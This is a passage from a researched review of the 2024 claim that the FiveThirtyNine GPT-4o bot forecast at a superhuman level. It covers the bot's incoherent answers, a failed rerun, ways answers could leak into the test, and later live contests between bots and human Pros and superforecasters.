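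Even on its makers' own figures, FiveThirtyNine does not meet FutureSearch's stricter definition, which requires consistently beating the crowd on many randomly chosen questions. Its makers reported roughly a tie, on a small set of questions that they had not shown to be a random sample. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the FiveThirtyNine report, later used a similar standard. In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025) gave a 60% chance that AIs would meaningfully outperform most trained humans at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. They counted a lower Brier score than Metaculus on a representative set of questions as sufficient. So 15 months after the FiveThirtyNine report, Khoja evidently did not think that AI had already met this standard.

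Mowshowitz objected that a good average doesn't make a system superhuman. He thought people usually use the word only for a system that is clearly better than humans in nearly every respect apart from cost, handles unusual cases and avoids idiotic mistakes. Phan and colleagues had anticipated this objection, writing that a forecasting bot could be superhuman on average and still have weak spots. They compared it to image classifiers, which researchers call superhuman at ImageNet, a standard test of labelling photographs, even though specially altered pictures can fool them.

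The analogy works only if the weak spots are rare in normal use. Someone has to design an altered picture to fool a classifier, whereas several of the weaknesses that Phan and colleagues listed would affect ordinary users:

- The bot did poorly on recent events and on questions that would resolve very soon. Unless it found articles saying otherwise, it assumed that Joe Biden was still running for president.
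- It knew nothing about subjects missing from both its training data and the news, such as something people had discussed only on X.
- It gave a probability even when the question made no sense.
- Its probabilities were not always consistent with one another, which they noted is also true of prediction markets.

FiveThirtyNine's makers had not tested it on financial markets either. They also warned that people may trust a machine's forecasts too readily, that forecasts can lead people to neglect unlikely disasters, and that some forecasts can help bring about the events they predict. They conceded that the bot was "decidedly subhuman in delimited ways", but did not think AI forecasting was subhuman overall.

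According to Mowshowitz, Hendrycks acknowledged that the bot did relatively worse on near-term questions like those on the betting site Polymarket. Yet Hendrycks expected AI to automate such markets soon. This weakness is hard to reconcile with the broad claim, because short-term questions are a large part of what forecasting sites and prediction markets offer.

### What users found in the demo

The demo was public, so people could start looking for mistakes the same day. A computational physicist asked whether Iran would possess a nuclear weapon before various years, ten years apart. The probability stayed the same between some dates and fell between others. Another user got 35% for 2030 but 30% for both 2040 and 2050. The probability should not fall for later dates, because a weapon that exists before 2030 also exists before 2040. The question could be read as asking whether Iran would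 still have a weapon on that date, so the physicist also asked whether Iran would "have ever possessed" one, and got much the same answers. The answers also varied between runs. Five attempts at the 2030 question gave between 30% and 33%, but five at the 2090 question gave between 30% and 60%.

The bot had similar trouble with very unlikely events. The physicist asked how likely the men's 100-metre record, Usain Bolt's 9.58 seconds, was to fall below various times by 2030. The bot gave a higher probability for a time below 7 seconds than for one below 8 seconds, although anyone who runs under 7 has also run under 8. It gave a 1 in 100,000 chance of a time below 0.1 seconds, which would require running faster than a supersonic jet. Another user asked whether two Californian teams would meet in the 2025 NBA finals. The bot gave this a 15% chance, but it was impossible because all the Californian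 teams play in the same conference and only one team from each conference reaches the finals.

Alexander asked whether Próspera, a new private city in Honduras, would have at least 1,000 residents in 2027. The bot gave a 35% chance, which he found reasonable, although it had not looked up the current population or growth rate. It then gave the same 35% for a population of 100,000 in 2028. When he asked whether Biden would still be president in October 2025, it discussed Biden's age and health and gave 55%. Biden had already left the race, and the bot took this into account when Alexander asked about 2029. He suspected that it had answered the 2025 question as if it were a more familiar one, whether Biden was too old to stay in office.

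These examples prove, without waiting for the events, that the bot was incoherent, but they are much weaker evidence about its average accuracy. The bot gave a 35% chance of an Iranian weapon before 2030 and 30% before 2040. Replacing both answers with 32.5% would improve the combined Brier score whatever happens, but if Iran gets no weapon before 2040, the improvement is only about 0.0006 per question. A forecaster can contradict itself like this and still score well, particularly if a test seldom asks about the same event twice. People also tend to share a bot's most ridiculous answers, and the physicist found some good ones too. The bot correctly accounted for the fact that Queen Elizabeth II had died and could not reach 100, and when he reversed a question, the two probabilities usually added up to within about 5 points of 100%.

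Users also questioned whether the news search affected the forecasts. A commenter on the forum asked FiveThirtyNine, and ordinary ChatGPT without the retrieved articles, whether China would land on the Moon before 2050, and got 85% from both. The physicist tried the bot's own prompt without articles and got 70% on the Moon question, and 20% instead of 18% on whether China would invade Taiwan by 2030. With so few trials and so much variation between runs, these comparisons can't show whether the search made a difference. Current news also matters less for an event decades away than for one next week, and Halawi and colleagues had found on hundreds of questions that adding news made GPT-4 more accurate.

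The short-term questions are better evidence of inaccuracy, because the physicist could compare the bot with a crowd on the same day. On 16 September 2024, he took five questions from Metaculus that were due to close within about two weeks:

| Event before 1 October 2024 | Metaculus | FiveThirtyNine |
|---|---|---|
| The US dollar closes at 0.935 euros or more | 1% | 65% |
| The US health secretary declares an mpox emergency | 5% | 20% |
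| Armed conflict with China causes military deaths | 1% | 30% |
| California's AI safety bill SB 1047 becomes law | 50% | 75% |
| Russia bans YouTube completely | 2% | 60% |

If the Metaculus probabilities were right, the bot's expected Brier score on these questions would be worse than the crowd's by 0.18, the average squared difference between their forecasts. Someone who answered 50% to all five would do worse than the crowd by the same amount. The problem is clearest in the dollar question, where the dollar was worth about 0.90 euros and would have had to rise by nearly 4% in two weeks. On one of five other questions, from the forecasting site Manifold, the bot nearly matched the crowd, giving Manchester City an 85% chance of topping the Premier League to the crowd's 82%. But it gave former president Jimmy Carter only a 35% chance of living another two weeks to reach 100, even after the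 physicist told it the date and that Carter was alive. Manifold's users gave him 95%.

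## Reruns, leaked answers and live tests: how the claim fared

### Halawi's rerun

Days after the announcement, Danny Halawi tested FiveThirtyNine on new questions and reported that it did much worse than the crowd. Halawi had led the study of the earlier GPT-4 forecasting system, so he knew the method well but had a competing result to defend. He ran CAIS's code, with the same models, prompts and news search, on 324 questions that opened after November 2023. The bot's Brier score was 0.195 and the crowd's was 0.141.

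That gap of 0.054 is about as large as the bot's lead over someone who answers 50% to everything. It is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the two scores typically differed by as much as 0.3 on a single question, the standard error over 324 independent questions would be about 0.017, less than a third of the gap.

The crowd also did worse on Halawi's questions than on CAIS's 177, where it scored 0.095, so his were probably harder. This may partly explain why the bot went from a near tie to a clear loss, since differences in skill show less on easy questions.

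Halawi published the result as a thread on X, not as a paper. One commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming* thought the scores were so bad that someone else should check the method or repeat the experiment before people relied on the result. Nobody appears to have done so. In a 2026 review of the research, Metaculus said FiveThirtyNine's result did not replicate, but the only rerun it cited was Halawi's.

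### How the answers could have leaked

Halawi also questioned the assumption that GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. GPT-4o could state that Mike Johnson had replaced Kevin McCarthy as Speaker of the US House of Representatives, which happened late that month and was also the subject of a Metaculus question. This is consistent with an October cutoff, so the example matters only if the test included questions that resolved that month.

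Paleka and colleagues found a possible case of a model trained on data from after its stated cutoff. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o normally answered that it had no information from November 2023 onward. But when the prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it answered that Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping on 15 November, a meeting that officials did not announce until 8 November. They could not confirm that the answer came from training data, since press reports in October had discussed a visit and the date might have been a guess. They advise leaving a few months between a model's stated cutoff and the first test question.

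The news search was another possible source of leaks. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran" and restricted the results to before October 2023. He chose the subject because CAIS had asked the bot, as an example, whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. Google dated the top result to August 2022, but the article included updates from 19 April 2024, so a bot that read it would have had news from 11 days before the deadline. Habryka looked at CAIS's code and found that it took the publication date from the page's hidden data, where the year was also 2022.

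After seeing a reply from a user called AdamK on the forecasting site Manifold, Habryka looked at the code again and edited his comment to confirm that the code also checked when a page was last updated. He still suspected that websites often record those dates wrongly, and offered to bet that the bot would do worse on future events than CAIS had reported.

CAIS's filter for articles that obviously contained later information also helped, but Paleka and colleagues explain why such a filter can't fully solve the problem. It misses some of these articles, and removing the others can make the test easier. Suppose a newspaper reports in March that two countries are about to sign a treaty, then updates the page in May to say the talks collapsed. A person forecasting in March would have read the original report and been misled. The filter discards the whole page, so the bot avoids that mistake.

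The writer Gwern Branwen described how search rankings could leak the answer even if no page had changed. If Israel attacked Iran, articles that had predicted an attack would rise in the rankings, while those that had dismissed the idea would sink or disappear. A bot that reads the top results would then be more likely to give the right answer, even though every article was written before the event.

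Paleka and colleagues found search results that fit this explanation. A search for "jan 6" restricted to before 2020 prominently returned results about US politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" restricted to before December 2018 featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic. Paleka and colleagues treat these cases as strong hints, because nobody outside Google can see how it would have ranked the same pages at the time.

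One remedy they suggest is to search a stored collection of articles from each period with a simple word-matching formula. Autocast had worked much like this, but FiveThirtyNine's makers used an ordinary search engine, which made leakage much harder to prevent.

A search can also return human forecasts of the same event. The 177 questions came from a public forecasting site, so the bot might have found the crowd's forecast, or similar odds quoted in articles, and repeated them. Matching the crowd would then show little forecasting ability.

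Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset from Halawi's earlier work also gave away their answers, in the same way as the one about Queen Elizabeth's 100th birthday. One asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, a question already settled by early 2024.

Nobody has measured how much these leaks improved FiveThirtyNine's score. Halawi's rerun kept CAIS's news search, so edited pages and favourable rankings could have helped the bot there too, but it still lost clearly. The search leaks alone therefore don't explain why it tied in one test and lost in the other. Differences between the two sets of questions, or GPT-4o's training on events near its cutoff, are more likely reasons.

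### A dispute without a retraction

FutureSearch had a commercial reason to doubt the claim, because much of its work would be obsolete if two simple prompts could produce superhuman forecasts. On 12 September 2024, it withdrew its mistaken criticism of the five forecasts. Its remaining objections did not depend on readers trusting the company.

FiveThirtyNine was one of four AI forecasting studies from 2024 that FutureSearch criticised for overstating their results. Schoenegger and colleagues, for example, tested a group of language models on 31 questions and counted two forecasters as equally good if their Brier scores were within 0.081. The human crowd scored 0.19, so the same rule would also count it as equally good as someone who always answers 50%, which scores 0.25.

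The thread announcing FiveThirtyNine on X had more than 500,000 views within two days. One commenter on the forum copy was annoyed that Hendrycks had left it up despite the criticism, and expected this to damage the reputation of AI safety researchers generally. Another thought that one or two weeks was a reasonable time for a first response, and that the quick public criticism had worked better than peer review often does. People on Manifold bet on whether someone would find "substantive issues" with the claim before 2025, and the odds that someone would were soon high.

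A Metaculus staff member invited Hendrycks to test the bot in the site's live tournament and offered to pay for its use of OpenAI's models. CAIS does not seem to have accepted, and Metaculus's 2026 review included no live result for FiveThirtyNine.

As far as the public record shows, Hendrycks and his colleagues never retracted the claim or issued a corrected report. CAIS's page still called the bot superhuman in June 2026. In August 2026 the forum copy still had the original scores and the defence of the word "superhuman".

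### Bots against professional forecasters

In the third quarter of 2024, when CAIS announced its claim, Metaculus entered a bot much like FiveThirtyNine in its live tournament. The bot gave GPT-4o recent news and a single prompt, and it finished fourth among the bots. This simple design was therefore among the best automated forecasters of its time, but a team of the best bots still lost clearly to the Pros.

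Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (September 2026) covers a season in which 173 bots answered 297 questions and ten Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on the other 198 questions and combined their forecasts, so luck on the shared questions could not help a bot get onto the team. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots answered during the last 90 minutes and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

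For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

Score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome / Pros' probability for it)

Zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the Pros did better. If the Pros give an event 80%, the bots give it 72% and it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.9), or about −10.5. These are the averages for each season in which Pros took part:

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
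|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The summer result comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, which Metaculus published on 1 December. The table's interval for this result is an estimate based on the reported p-value of 0.935. A score of −0.26 means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 0.3% lower, in relative terms, than the Pros did. In spring 2025, the bots' probability was about 18% lower.

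The bots did not improve steadily. Their scores fell during the first half of 2025, though the intervals are so wide that their true level may have stayed the same throughout the first four seasons. The change between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is too large to dismiss as chance, because the two intervals don't overlap. The change from spring to summer could easily be chance. The last two results don't prove that the teams are equally good, since either could still be several points better.

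The best individual Pros also remain ahead of the best individual bots. In spring, Pros took nine of the top ten places in a combined ranking. In summer, according to Wilson, they took the top four places and six of the top ten. A bot team's score also depends on which bots are included. When Metaculus combined all 274 bots from the summer tournament instead of the best ten, the score was −12.08.

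CAIS had compared GPT-4o with the crowd, and losing to Pros doesn't show that it was worse than the crowd. Metaculus's continuous ranking of AI models is more relevant. Metaculus gives each model current news and much the same prompt, combines five of its forecasts, and sets GPT-4o's skill at zero. On this scale the Pros are at about 36, and in May 2026 the best model was at about 20. Astral Codex Ten described that model as still only approaching the crowd, so a GPT-4o bot with one prompt was at least 20 points short of the crowd.

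This is stronger evidence against the 2024 claim than Halawi's rerun, because it comes from live questions and doesn't depend on one person's choice of test set. It is still indirect, since Metaculus used its own prompt. But a different prompt is unlikely to close a gap that took more than a year of new models to narrow, and Metaculus found in its experiments that the model mattered more than the prompt.

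Simple bots also no longer rank near the top. Metaculus's best single-prompt bot came first in early 2025 and second that spring, but 18th in spring 2026. The leading entries now run several searches, check official sources and combine forecasts from several models or repeated runs.

### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

ForecastBench, the live test run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of each round's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Software generates the rest from data series. One such question is whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual over the next few months.

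In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gave superforecasters a score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, a score of 0.101 (lower is better). GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 0.131. The general public's median forecast had fallen from second place, behind superforecasters, to 22nd in a year. FRI estimated that AI would catch up with superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The next gap FRI published between superforecasters and the best model, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, was 0.017, down from 0.020.

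By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could no longer find a statistically significant difference between the top AI systems and superforecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranked a system from Cassi AI first among the AI entries (p = 0.41 for its difference from superforecasters). Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median.

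The human forecasts still date from 2024 and cover different questions, as Hatch complained, so FRI adjusts each Brier score for the question's difficulty. For market questions, it estimates difficulty from how well the market did. For data questions, it uses a statistical model that compares forecasters through others who answered some of the same questions.

This kind of comparison can mislead when the forecasters used as a common reference get better or worse over time. Suppose superforecasters beat an older model by 0.03 in 2024, and a new system beats the same model by 0.03 in 2026. The new system then looks as good as the superforecasters. But the older model's knowledge is two years more out of date by 2026. If it forecasts worse as a result, beating it by 0.03 is easier than it was in 2024, and the comparison overstates the new system's skill.

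On market questions, FRI gives systems in its main ranking the market's current forecast. In 2025 it found that GPT-4.5 mostly copied that forecast, with a correlation of 0.994 between the two. Later systems may add more of their own analysis, but part of their accuracy on these questions could still come from the human crowd's forecasts.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* repeats the objection to the 2024 forecasts. The company has an interest in the answer, but FRI acknowledges the problem and planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026. Hatch says that Good Judgment has invited the leading AI companies to a contest on the same questions at the same time, and that none has accepted. Hatch adds that Metaculus's Pros are not superforecasters, so the Metaculus results can't show how AI compares with superforecasters.

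People and bots compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August a bot was leading the unfinished summer contest and bots held five of the top ten places. A year earlier de Neufville, a forecaster who now works with Preseen, had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks the models' main advantage is speed, since they can do a week's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's bot read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian electoral board's files.

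Fifty questions are too few to separate forecasters of similar skill, and with many bots entered, one has a good chance of getting lucky. Still, these results agree with the larger tests. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that general chatbots are about six months behind the specialised systems. He thinks the main uncertainty now is how well AI forecasters handle other kinds of question, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

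AI is therefore clearly better at forecasting than the general public, and a team of the best bots is statistically tied with a team of Metaculus Pros. The best individual Pros still rank above the best individual bots. Specialised systems probably also match superforecasters on ForecastBench's yes-or-no questions, though nobody has yet tested the two groups on the same questions at the same time.
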